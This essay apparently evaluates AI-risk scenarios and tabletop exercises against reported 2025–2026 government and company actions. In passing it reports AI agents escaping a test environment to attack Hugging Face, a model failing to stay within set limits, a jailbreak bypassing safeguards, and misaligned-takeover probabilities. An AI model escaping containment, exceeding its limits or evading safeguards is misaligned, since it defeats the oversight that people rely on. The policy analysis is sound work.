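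The closest evidence on nationalization comes from the Two Moonshots scenario, in which China has launched a national AI programme and an American company asks Washington for support. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players often advocated capital investment and stressed the need for a framework for government and companies to work together. This is closer to soft nationalization than to Aschenbrenner's merger of the labs, but the scenario pushed players toward this response by opening with a company that wanted help.

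Governments can find it harder to restrain a company they have backed. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three sessions about FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals use for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had publicly funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open model with few safeguards, and officials lost their initial leverage. The American president in *AI 2027* has a similar problem because he backed OpenBrain long before anyone asks him to stop it.

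RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and social disruption draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. Players acting for governments did not settle whether to race or slow down. They worried that speeding up AI adoption to keep pace with China would worsen instability at home, and that slowing down would weaken the country economically and geopolitically. In nearly every game, they also warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment schemes could respond.

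Public anger helps bring about the slowdown vote in *AI 2027*, but officials may find it harder to interpret than the scenario implies. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the Societal Warfare scenario describes seven games in which China exploited Americans' grievances about AI before escalating to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence in time to respond. A real president might dismiss a genuine movement for a pause as a foreign operation, or hesitate to act against an actual foreign operation.

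| Exercise | Runs | Scripted opening | What players acting for governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Over 30 | AI surpasses human coders; China steals it | Cyberattacks every time; sometimes ceded power to the leading company; no counts |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 in the facilitators' study | Governments and companies compete to develop AI | Agreements, often under strain; a total chip export ban in one session |
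| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack of unknown origin | Incompatible responses, depending on whom they blamed |
| RAND, Cyber Surprise | 6 | China gains a cyber advantage through AI | Many favoured sabotage or using access before it vanished |
| RAND, FlowGPT | 3 | Criminals misuse a state-backed model | Debated when to call it a crisis and how to act against the company |

RAND has run many more games than the table shows. Its *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control covers 26 games across five scenarios, including one about energy on the Korean Peninsula, and its *Infinite Potential* report on Europe covers 17. The reports overlap, so these totals cannot be added. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a different kind of RAND game, in which players act as national leaders bringing AGI into their societies amid economic, military and cultural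 problems, rather than as advisers in a single emergency.

AI companies also run exercises, but privately. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* cited an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others were rehearsing for an AI that damages banks, power supplies or communications. The planners expect that Congress would probably try to slow or shut down AI development after such an event and would face significant obstacles. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider Congress too slow and divided to stop the leading company. The companies haven't published their results, so outsiders can't tell whether the planners' expectation came from how people played or from what the planners already believed.

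### Why play is weak evidence of probability

A tabletop exercise provides evidence about how likely a reaction is with its particular players, script and rules. That can differ a lot from how likely the reaction is when the alarm is real, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

The small number of runs is the easiest problem to quantify. If players made the same choice in all four runs of a scenario, and the runs were independent, the true chance of that choice could still be as low as 47 per cent. At that chance, all four runs would produce it about 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴). A reaction that never occurred in 30 independent runs could still have a probability of nearly 10 per cent. Real runs provide less evidence than independent ones because they share organisers and scripts, and often draw players from the same circle of acquaintances.

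Players are not a random sample of officials. People request a session from the AI Futures Project by filling in a form, and those who spend an afternoon simulating the end of human control probably take the idea more seriously than the average cabinet secretary. RAND chooses players for their careers and experience, including some former senior national security officials, but asks them to represent an office's interests without imitating anyone who has held it. The result is closer to what a sensible official might advise than to what a particular president would do. The Principals Committee also only makes recommendations, so even a perfectly realistic session would leave out the president's decision.

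Organisers also decide what the AI can do. If it always reaches superintelligence on schedule, players never see a government wait and turn out to be right. The person playing the AI can also make it too weak or too strong. Adler points out that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's, but the player in the "Optimal China" run doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as they are in these games, where the AI takes advantage of any conflict between people.

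Players in tabletop exercises don't risk losing an election, a fortune or a city. This could make them too willing to sabotage China, because they face no missile strikes in return, and too willing to pause AI development, because they face no complaints from shareholders. Because the direction of the error is unclear, a forecaster can't correct for it by shifting every estimate towards caution.

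Tabletop exercises also compress time. In the AI Futures Project's game, half an hour stands for several months. Lawsuits, congressional hearings and quarrels between departments are hard to fit into half an hour, so exercises probably make governments look more unified and decisive than they are. RAND's two-hour format has less of this problem because a real emergency meeting could plausibly last that long.

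The organisers make modest claims for their exercises. The AI Futures Project says that its exercise has helped its own thinking and that of many participants, and that every run is different. Smith and colleagues defend games as a way to explore a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they relate. They ran their sessions to learn what information, capabilities and plans players wanted, and they say that judging which policies are best will require many more runs of each scenario. Their finding that nobody had a plan is probably more reliable than any count of votes would be, since it depends less on who is playing. A participant in another organisation's simulation, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, likewise said there was "no plan, no manual" for such contingencies.

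Comparisons within an exercise can show what a government's reaction may depend on, but not how often that reaction would happen. RAND's players changed their advice when they changed their minds about who was responsible, and the outcome of the AI Futures Project's game changed when a different country sought the pause.

More runs of the exercise could make the statistics more reliable. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the AI Futures Project sought a developer for an online version that it hoped millions of people would eventually play, with language models in the other roles. One reader who wanted to build it asked for a written account of the exercise, having found "precious little mechanical information" on the *AI 2027* website. Outsiders need the rules to repeat the game and check its results. A million players would give a precise estimate of what the public does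 in a game against language models, but the same team would still write the script, and a handful of officials would still make the real decision.

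## The assumed reactions against the events of 2025 and 2026

In 2026, officials began to face some of the decisions that people make in tabletop exercises. One order from Washington took a leading AI model off the market for about 18 days. The White House later signed a voluntary accord with AI companies and agreed to talk to China about AI incidents. Companies also held back some of their work. These events allow a first, small check on what the scenarios assumed about governments.

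### What the grading of AI 2027 covers

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compares their scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, which was 1 if reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast, and put the overall pace at roughly 0.65. A plain average of all 15 numerical predictions gives 0.75, but seven of them concern compute, so they grouped the predictions into categories before averaging, which gave between 0.58 and 0.66. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while the best score on a test of repairing real software was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85.

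Nearly all of this concerns technology and business, because the chapters on 2025 contain almost no predictions about governments. The closest they come is when OpenBrain reassures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the hacking and bioweapon abilities described in the same passage but not the reassurance. The 0.65 therefore measures how well the team forecast AI progress, and an accurate revenue forecast is no reason to trust the scenario's predictions about what the president will do.

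AI 2027 put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the real lead at the end of 2025 looked more like zero to two months. In a race that close, the government has to deal with several companies at once, as it did in 2026.

The pace of progress also affects who will make the main decision. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and its committee votes 30 months later. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the vote would come after about 46 months (30 ÷ 0.65), in February 2029, a month after the next president takes office. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect a still later takeoff once they allow for slower growth in compute and staff. Faster progress in 2026 would move the vote back into Donald Trump's term. But if the pace of 2025 is a fair guide, forecasters can learn little from his administration's reactions about the person who would face the choice.

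The scenario's American government takes its first small step, a quiet defence contract, in late 2026. If real events move at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, June 2026 corresponds to about January 2026 in the story. At full pace, it corresponds to June 2026. Either way, the real government took strong action before the scenario's government had done anything.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

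Anthropic's Fable 5 was a model for the general public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only selected users could access it because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees and did not explain the security concern in detail.

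Anthropic switched the models off for Americans because it could not reliably screen users by nationality, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains. The department had not told it to do this, so the suspension was partly a side effect of a narrower order.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, cited a section of the export regulations and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes it as an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence without first writing a general rule. The essay adds that nobody has settled whether a company "exports" anything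 when its model answers a foreigner's question. According to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The government was worried about a jailbreak that would let Fable 5's users bypass its safeguards and gain the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) names Amazon as the partner that reported the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. According to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026), the company also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases of frontier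 models.

The Commerce Department first let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for security weaknesses proactively, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about any malicious use.

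The episode supports one of the most important assumptions in *AI 2027*, that the executive branch can stop a leading company by itself. It needed only one letter, and the episode was over before Congress or an ordinary lawsuit could have settled it. The episode also shows that a company can't count on goodwill for protection. Lifland told AXRP that the companies in the scenario keep officials informed partly because they fear the consequences of being caught hiding something, but Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the government for weeks before the launch and still lost access to its own product.

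The scenario was less accurate about what officials would tolerate. In its account of July 2027, evaluators show that a newly public model can help amateurs design biological weapons, and no official tries to delay the release. In June 2026, officials actually restricted a public model over a much smaller danger, if Anthropic described it fairly. Forecasts built by writing down the most likely development each month tend to leave out abrupt orders like this one.

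CFG's Diplomacy scenario comes closer to what happened, because its governments restrict the release of models while companies continue to develop them. The June order affected development only indirectly, by denying the models to foreign staff. If officials had applied the same standard to every company, and Anthropic was right about the effect, the United States would have halted new releases without planning to.

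How much one order should change a forecaster's mind depends on how likely she thinks each kind of government was to issue it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks this government is equally likely to be firm or mostly hands-off. She thinks a firm government would have issued such an order with a probability of 0.6, and a hands-off one with a probability of 0.3. After the order, her probability that the government is firm rises from 50 to 67 per cent (0.6 ÷ 0.9). But the order ended after 18 days in return for fairly modest promises, so she could also argue that a hands-off government was almost as likely to issue it, in which case her estimate would barely change.

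### An order for one company and a request for another

While the suspension was still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and was the first of its kind before a public release, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026). OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo cited in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI said publicly that this should not become permanent.

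A source told Gold that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. So two companies had similarly capable models in the same month, but one received an order and the other a request. This fits poorly with scenarios in which capability largely determines the government's reaction. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since Fable 5 was already on sale when the jailbreak came to light, whereas OpenAI could adjust its plans before the launch. But Anthropic was also already in conflict with the government.

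Earlier in 2026, the defence secretary threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic because the company would not allow two military uses of its model. In late June, TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* still described Anthropic as being in a legal and regulatory battle with the government. In *AI 2027*, the White House gains control of OpenBrain by adding terms to a defence contract, which the company accepts. The scenario does not anticipate a company using its own terms to limit the government, as Anthropic did.

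The dispute fits Aschenbrenner's view that the armed forces will want command of the best AI, and that officials will use threats well short of seizure to get it. It counts against his expectation that the labs will join the state's effort more or less willingly. Still, only one company refused, and it objected to two uses. A different company or defence secretary might have reached a compromise.

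The government wanted fewer restrictions from Anthropic in one case and stronger safeguards in the other. In both cases, officials may have wanted to decide who may use a powerful model and for what. Some legislators share the military worry. Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April where one member feared that AI systems might, for "moral" reasons, stop American forces from using lethal force. A government that thinks like this could take firm control of AI without slowing it down.

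Among forecasts of state control, the gradual ones fit June best. Approving GPT-5.6's customers one by one belongs to the second of *The Cairo Review*'s three stages, in which the government gains a say over releases. But the article appeared that same month, so June hardly counts as a successful prediction. The process was much less orderly than the three stages suggest. An executive order in early June had asked companies to offer advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before release, but nobody had yet set up the framework, and companies did not know which agency was in charge. Brad Carson, who runs a political action committee on AI safety, told Gold that the approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". The Commerce Department sent the order to Anthropic and White House offices made the request to OpenAI, whereas most scenarios, and nearly all the game-theoretic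 models, treat the government as a single decision-maker.

### Restraint that came from the companies

In July 2026, intruders attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, which had escaped the environment meant to contain them during a test of hacking skills. It was the summer's most alarming event, and it closely resembled something from a scenario.

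In CFG's Diplomacy scenario, the American president asks companies to pause deployments after an agent escapes and steals about $140,000. After the real attack, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI, but the more immediate restraint came from the companies. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic said that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits people set for it in internal tests.

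| When (2026) | Who decided | What they held back |
|---|---|---|
| 12–30 June | Commerce Department | Foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5; in effect, everyone's |
| Late June | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Wide release of GPT-5.6 |
| August | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments, for several weeks |
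| September | OpenAI | More work with its most capable models; the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

The government's interventions concerned who could use a finished model, while the companies themselves interrupted training. In most scenarios, by contrast, a state or a committee decides whether development continues, and company leaders argue that it should, as OpenBrain's do in *AI 2027*.

In Plan C of *AI 2040*, a leading lab pauses, but Lifland's definition requires a slowdown of at least a month, and OpenAI's pause in August lasted two weeks. Later pauses might bring the total above a month, but pausing one kind of training doesn't necessarily delay a company's next model by as long, and shelving a release may not delay research at all. So 2026 looks more like the race in Plan D, with occasional pauses, than like Plan C.

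The pauses slightly weaken the common claim that no company can slow down alone. A company can apparently stop for a few weeks after its own systems embarrass it, and it may have strong commercial reasons to do so, since customers and insurers dislike hacks. But no company is known to have given up its place in the race in 2026 because of a warning that its rivals did not share. Employees seem to have drawn a similar conclusion, since their open letter of July, *Pacing the Frontier*, appealed to Washington. In *AI 2027*, one whistleblower gives the warning from inside, and the White House then tightens its control. The real letter came from a much larger group, and the Accord that the White House signed two months later does not limit the pace of development.

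The forecaster with the invented numbers might put the probability that the companies would be left to handle the Hugging Face attack at 0.3 under a firm government and 0.6 under a hands-off one. Her estimate would then fall from 67 per cent back to 50, where it was before the two striking events.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, the White House presented an accord with leading AI companies and an executive order. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" in official use with the president's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them.

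The companies promised to set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do, to work with outside auditors and to create independent committees that oversee the people running the controls. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, notes that Trump called the Accord morally binding and emphasised self-regulation. On 3 December, officials met Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

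- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for monitoring its models' alignment, so that they do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies have minimum standards for these controls.
- By the same day, an independent committee of each company's board aims to meet and review compliance.

The concern about models entering other systems suggests that the summer's incidents influenced the text. The fictional Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* includes government employees and can stop the use of a model, while under the Accord, each company's own directors review whether the company has kept its commitments. If a safety team found evidence in early 2027 like the evidence against Agent-4, the Accord would not give any government official a vote on whether to stop using the model.

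This arrangement is close to MIRI's Light-Touch scenario, which MIRI's team expected in the short term and thought untenable in the long term. The Accord confirms the short-term forecast, but it is too early to test the long-term one. Forecasters will learn more when the deadlines arrive. If a company had hired no auditor by then, Washington's response would show whether it was willing to act on a broken promise.

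In early October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force must coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead and develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (quoted in Mint, *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*). On 5 November the Justice Department launched its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called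 the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

With an intelligence chief leading the Force, the government seems to treat AI first as a matter of national security, as Aschenbrenner predicted. The Force's name makes it sound closer to his forecast than it is. He expected a government-led effort to build superintelligence, whereas the Force coordinates policy on the AI that companies already sell. The word "superintelligence" now appears throughout official documents, so searching for it is a poor way to check his forecast. The Force's duty to write plans addresses a complaint from players in RAND's exercises, who wanted a prewritten plan for a rogue AI, but it is weak evidence that good plans will exist when officials need them.

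### Talks with China and the refusal to brake

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) prints both governments' versions of the agreement, which match closely except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the first meeting by November.

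Bessent described the American aims before he left for a summit in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between them.

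The incident channel addresses a problem that arose in RAND's Robot Insurgency game, where players did not know whom to blame for the cyberattack. A call from Beijing might settle the question in an hour if Washington believed it. No public evidence yet shows that the channel works in a crisis.

The agreement offers much less evidence about the treaties that the scenarios debate. It does not limit training or require chip counts or inspections, so neither government can be assured that the other has stopped anything. It is modest evidence against *AI 2027*, in which diplomats achieve nothing before superintelligent AIs take over the negotiations, and for *AI 2040*, which needs the two governments to be talking. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a longer, safer slowdown for *AI 2027* and found the geopolitical assumptions very hard to make realistic. A dialogue makes those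 assumptions slightly easier to accept, but the two governments had the same sort of incentive to talk before the summit, and they can stop talking after a quarrel over Taiwan. Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A by the time it interviewed him in August.

At the September summit, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, The Straits Times reports. According to iDNES.cz, he does not share experts' fears of losing control of AI and insists that nobody can slow its development. His position closely resembles that of the president in the race ending of *AI 2027*, who turns down a pause because the United States is winning. Yet in June, Trump's own Commerce Department had taken one of the most advanced American models off the market. A forecaster relying on his speeches would have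 missed that intervention, and one relying on the intervention would have expected more than a voluntary accord in September.

### Whether capability is still too low to test the scenarios

A defender of the scenarios can reply that the governments in them act strongly only when AI is far more capable than it was in 2026. The committee in *AI 2027* votes when AI has multiplied the speed of research by 50. *AI 2040* calls for aggressive slowing to begin roughly when AI can fully automate coding. Aschenbrenner expected The Project no earlier than late 2026. On this view, the absence of a merger, a treaty or a halt does not yet show that the scenarios are wrong.

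The reply is fair for those scenarios, and the evidence on capability is still unsettled. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a think tank report on the argument behind the employees' letter, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but finds that much less is known about how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. Washington may be waiting for the danger to become clearer, or it might wait whatever the evidence, and its behaviour in 2026 doesn't show which.

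Some scenarios set a lower threshold, so the reply doesn't apply to them. In CFG's Arms Race, the trigger comes in mid-2026, when a company shows the National Security Council a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software. This was a good prediction, since Mythos frightened officials for the same reason at about the same time. The scenario's government reacts by forming a secret partnership with three labs. No such partnership became public in the real 2026, but only about 200 people know of it in the story, so outsiders would not have seen a real one. The reaction to CFG's escaped agent is a clearer test, because a president's request to pause deployments would have been public.

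The reply that AI was not yet capable enough also needs a stated threshold. Without one, a forecaster could use it to explain every case of inaction, and no event could count against the forecast. *AI 2027* does better than most forecasts because it ties its government's reactions to described abilities, such as an AI that makes research 25 times faster. Anyone can later check whether AI had that ability and what the White House did then.

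Weak early measures could matter when stronger AI arrives. Officials and companies now know that a licence letter can take a model off the market in an evening. If a safety team raised the alarm in 2027, directors on a board committee and perhaps Clayton's Force would probably be the first to consider it, because those bodies already exist. *AI 2027* introduces its committee only after the alarm. Congress may also play a larger part than it does in the scenario. Engadget expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to investigate what the AI companies did over the previous two years, and Congress can issue subpoenas however capable the models are.

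Governments might even take strong action before the scenarios' threshold is reached, and for different reasons. IFP recommends preparing now partly because disruption from AI could produce a political backlash and badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban could slow AI development considerably, and voters might demand it because of jobs or electricity prices, even if nobody in government had concluded that the AI was misaligned.

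## How the probabilities of the branches are justified

A forecaster could update her estimate by a definite amount after the June order to Anthropic and the September Accord only if she had written it down beforehand. Most of the scenarios give no such estimate. The exception is *AI 2040*, which gives a probability for most of the plans a president might follow.

### Which scenarios give branch weights

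| Work | What the authors commit to |
|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | A government project is inevitable; no number |
| *AI 2027* | The race ending is more likely than the slowdown ending; no number |
| MIRI's four scenarios | Light-Touch is likely at first but cannot last; no numbers |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mutual sabotage is the default; no number |
| Government Office for Science | No likelihoods, by design |
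| CFG | No likelihoods, by design |
| *AI 2040* | Five authors each estimate how likely the plans are |

There is little evidence of how likely the *AI 2027* team considered each ending. The host of AXRP told Lifland that, according to the text, the team thought the race ending more likely, and later called it "the ending you think is more likely". Lifland didn't correct him either time, but said that the team considered both endings plausible. He also said that the authors put different probabilities on a slowdown going well, but didn't say what those probabilities were.

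The later scenario, *AI 2040*, offers an indirect estimate. It refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027* for what follows Plan D (racing), and to the slowdown ending for what follows Plan C (using up part of the lead). Hamamoto reports that the authors give Plan D a 25 to 50 per cent chance and Plan C 10 to 20 per cent. Each author's numbers must therefore make Plan D between 1.25 and 5 times as likely as Plan C. If those were the only two possibilities, the race would have a 56 to 83 per cent chance.

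Lifland gives Plan C a 40 per cent chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover, so the probability of a slowdown of this kind that leaves people in control is about 4 to 8 per cent. These figures are for a president's choice in 2029, whereas in *AI 2027* a committee votes. They are a rough guide to what the team believed in July 2026, and may differ from what it believed in April 2025.

### The odds in AI 2040

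Lifland, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Dean and Greenblatt, five of the six authors, estimated how likely each plan is. Hamamoto gives the ranges below. The last column repeats Lifland's estimates of what would follow.

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% |
| B, sabotage of China | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+, domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
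| C, burning the lead | 10–20% | 40% |
| D, race | 25–50% | 25% |

All five forecasters consider Plan D the most likely. Larsen gives it 50 per cent, Kokotajlo and Dean 30, Greenblatt 28 and Lifland 25. Larsen's estimate raises the average to about 33 per cent. The shutdown, Plan S, has no range of its own because the forecasters count it under "Other".

These probabilities are personal judgements. The paper calls them "rough best guesses" and says that its recommendation depends on their broad pattern, not on the specific values. A range of 3 to 15 per cent means that the most doubtful author chose 3 and the most hopeful chose 15. It is not a margin of error, because it doesn't show how unsure either of them was.

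80,000 Hours gives a higher range of 5 to 20 per cent, but for "Plan A (or something like it)". That looser description covers more futures, such as a deal with inspections but without published research, so it should have a higher probability. The two ranges are therefore compatible, although differences in timing or in who was asked may also explain part of the gap.

Kokotajlo's remarks in the same interview help explain why the authors give their favourite plan such low odds. The full plan needs a major deal with China, companies forced to go much slower than full speed, and total research transparency. He thinks the first two are unlikely and the third is probably the least likely of all. If each had an even chance given the ones before it, to use invented numbers, the full plan would have a 12.5 per cent chance, and a version without the transparency would have 25 per cent.

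### How Kokotajlo changed his estimate

By 3 August 2026, less than four weeks after *AI 2040* came out, Kokotajlo had raised his probability for Plan A, the verified slowdown, from 15 to 18 per cent and lowered his probability for Plan D, the race, from 30 to 20 per cent. The host of the Lawfare podcast read out these figures and linked them to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and Kokotajlo did not dispute them.

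The size of the change shows how strong he thought the evidence was. Plan D's odds fell from 0.30/0.70 to 0.20/0.80, or about 0.58 times their earlier value. In effect, he treated the news as a little over half as likely in a world heading for Plan D as in other worlds. Plan A's odds rose by a factor of only about 1.24. The evidence therefore counted against racing much more than it counted for a deal with China. That is sensible, because a frightening accident gives Washington reasons to restrain companies but doesn't make Beijing easier to negotiate with. Of the ten points that Plan D lost, three went to Plan A. The host did not say how the other seven were divided, and it matters whether they went to regulation or to sabotage.

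Other events probably contributed. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he found the July letter from employees of AI companies very encouraging. He summed it up as "How about not plan D?" and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. A week earlier he had told 80,000 Hours that the government's side of the problem was going better than he had expected. In *AI 2027* the leading company wins over the White House, but the real administration fought Anthropic and was more willing to restrain companies than he had predicted. He added that personalities might partly explain this, and that OpenAI might have captured the administration if it had been in the lead.

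He also thought alignment was going somewhat worse than expected. The Hugging Face attack was more egregious misbehaviour than anything *AI 2027* depicts for 2026. An accident like this can therefore affect both columns of the table, making cautious plans more likely but lowering any given plan's chance of success. A forecaster who then revises only the plans' weights will be too optimistic.

Readers who read only the scenario's supplement would miss the revision. Hamamoto rechecked his guide against the originals on 4 October, and it still lists 30 per cent as Kokotajlo's figure for Plan D. The revised numbers don't reflect the White House Accord or the agreement on a dialogue with China, which both came later.

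### Multiplying the weights by the outcomes

A forecaster can combine the two columns into one overall probability. She multiplies each plan's weight by the chance of avoiding a takeover under that plan, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the weights:

P(no takeover) = Σ (weight × outcome) / Σ weight

The ranges allow two extreme cases. At the racing end, Plan D gets its highest weight and every other plan its lowest. At the cautious end, the reverse is true. With Lifland's outcome estimates, the sums are:

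Racing end: (3 × 72 + 8 × 50 + 8 × 45 + 10 × 40 + 50 × 25) / 79 ≈ 33 per cent

Cautious end: (15 × 72 + 15 × 50 + 25 × 45 + 20 × 40 + 25 × 25) / 100 ≈ 44 per cent

These totals are calculated from the published ranges, and neither set of weights comes from any one author. Even at the cautious end, the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover is below 50 per cent. Applying the same method to Lifland's estimates of the chance of a great future gives about 16 and 23 per cent.

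At the racing end, the weights leave 21 per cent for "Other", and dividing by 79 treats those futures as being, on average, as safe as the rest. Some would be much safer, such as a lasting shutdown, and some would be worse, such as a race in which companies spend less than 1 per cent of their resources on safety. If the whole 21 per cent were as safe as Plan A, the total would rise to 41 per cent. If all of it had a 10 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover, the total would fall to 28 per cent. At the cautious end, the weights add up to 100 per cent, which leaves nothing for a shutdown or any other future not on the list.

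Changing the weights from one extreme to the other moves the total by about 11 points. Disagreement about Plan D alone can move it much further. With the racing weights, replacing Lifland's 25 per cent for Plan D with Kokotajlo's 10 gives a total of 24 per cent, and replacing it with Greenblatt's 55 gives 52. The comparison is rough because, according to Hamamoto, the individual figures rest on looser assumptions than Lifland's table.

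A forecaster who was far more hopeful about governments could reach a similar total. Suppose she gave Plan A 40 per cent, Plan D 20, Plan B 10, and C+ and C 15 each. With Lifland's outcomes, her total would be about 52 per cent, almost exactly what Greenblatt's figure for Plan D gives with the racing weights. To tell whether a forecaster trusts governments to act or thinks alignment is fairly easy, readers need her probability for each plan and her estimate of the outcome under it, not just the total.

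### What the judgements rest on

**Expert judgement.** The best argument for trusting the forecasters is their record. thezvi points out that Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, resembles the real 2026, and that Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in a ranking of AI forecasters in 2025. This record is a good reason to take their views on AI progress seriously, but a weaker reason to trust their views on how presidents will act. The team's published grading of *AI 2027* covered almost nothing that a government did, and Kokotajlo says that he was wrong about how the Trump administration would behave. He seems to have since moved his estimates in the right direction.

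The five authors also spent most of a year on the same scenario, so their agreement that Plan D is the most likely plan is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts would be. Agreement between different scenarios has the same weakness. CFG, for example, gathered informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, while building its own.

Lifland's outcome estimates assume that a government attempts a plan from early 2029, after an election about AI, but the decision could come sooner. Kokotajlo puts an even chance on the full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. In August the team estimated that reality was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, according to Hamamoto, which is faster than its estimate for 2025. At that pace, the scenario's committee vote of October 2027 would fall between January and November 2028, before the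 next president takes office. Weights that assume a newly elected president with a mandate would then not apply, because an outgoing administration that had never campaigned on the question would still be in office. That administration might be more likely to follow Plan D simply by not deciding.

**Historical analogy.** The precedents for Plan A are mostly arms control agreements. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that nuclear non-proliferation resembles his plan because the leading power restrained itself to get a deal. He also sees two differences that give Americans more reason to want a deal on AI than on nuclear weapons. A misaligned AI would be much more dangerous to its owner than nuclear weapons are, and a president could hardly use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, raised a difference that makes a deal look less likely: arms control took about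 40 years to build, piece by piece, in response to particular crises. *AI 2040* allows its two governments about a year.

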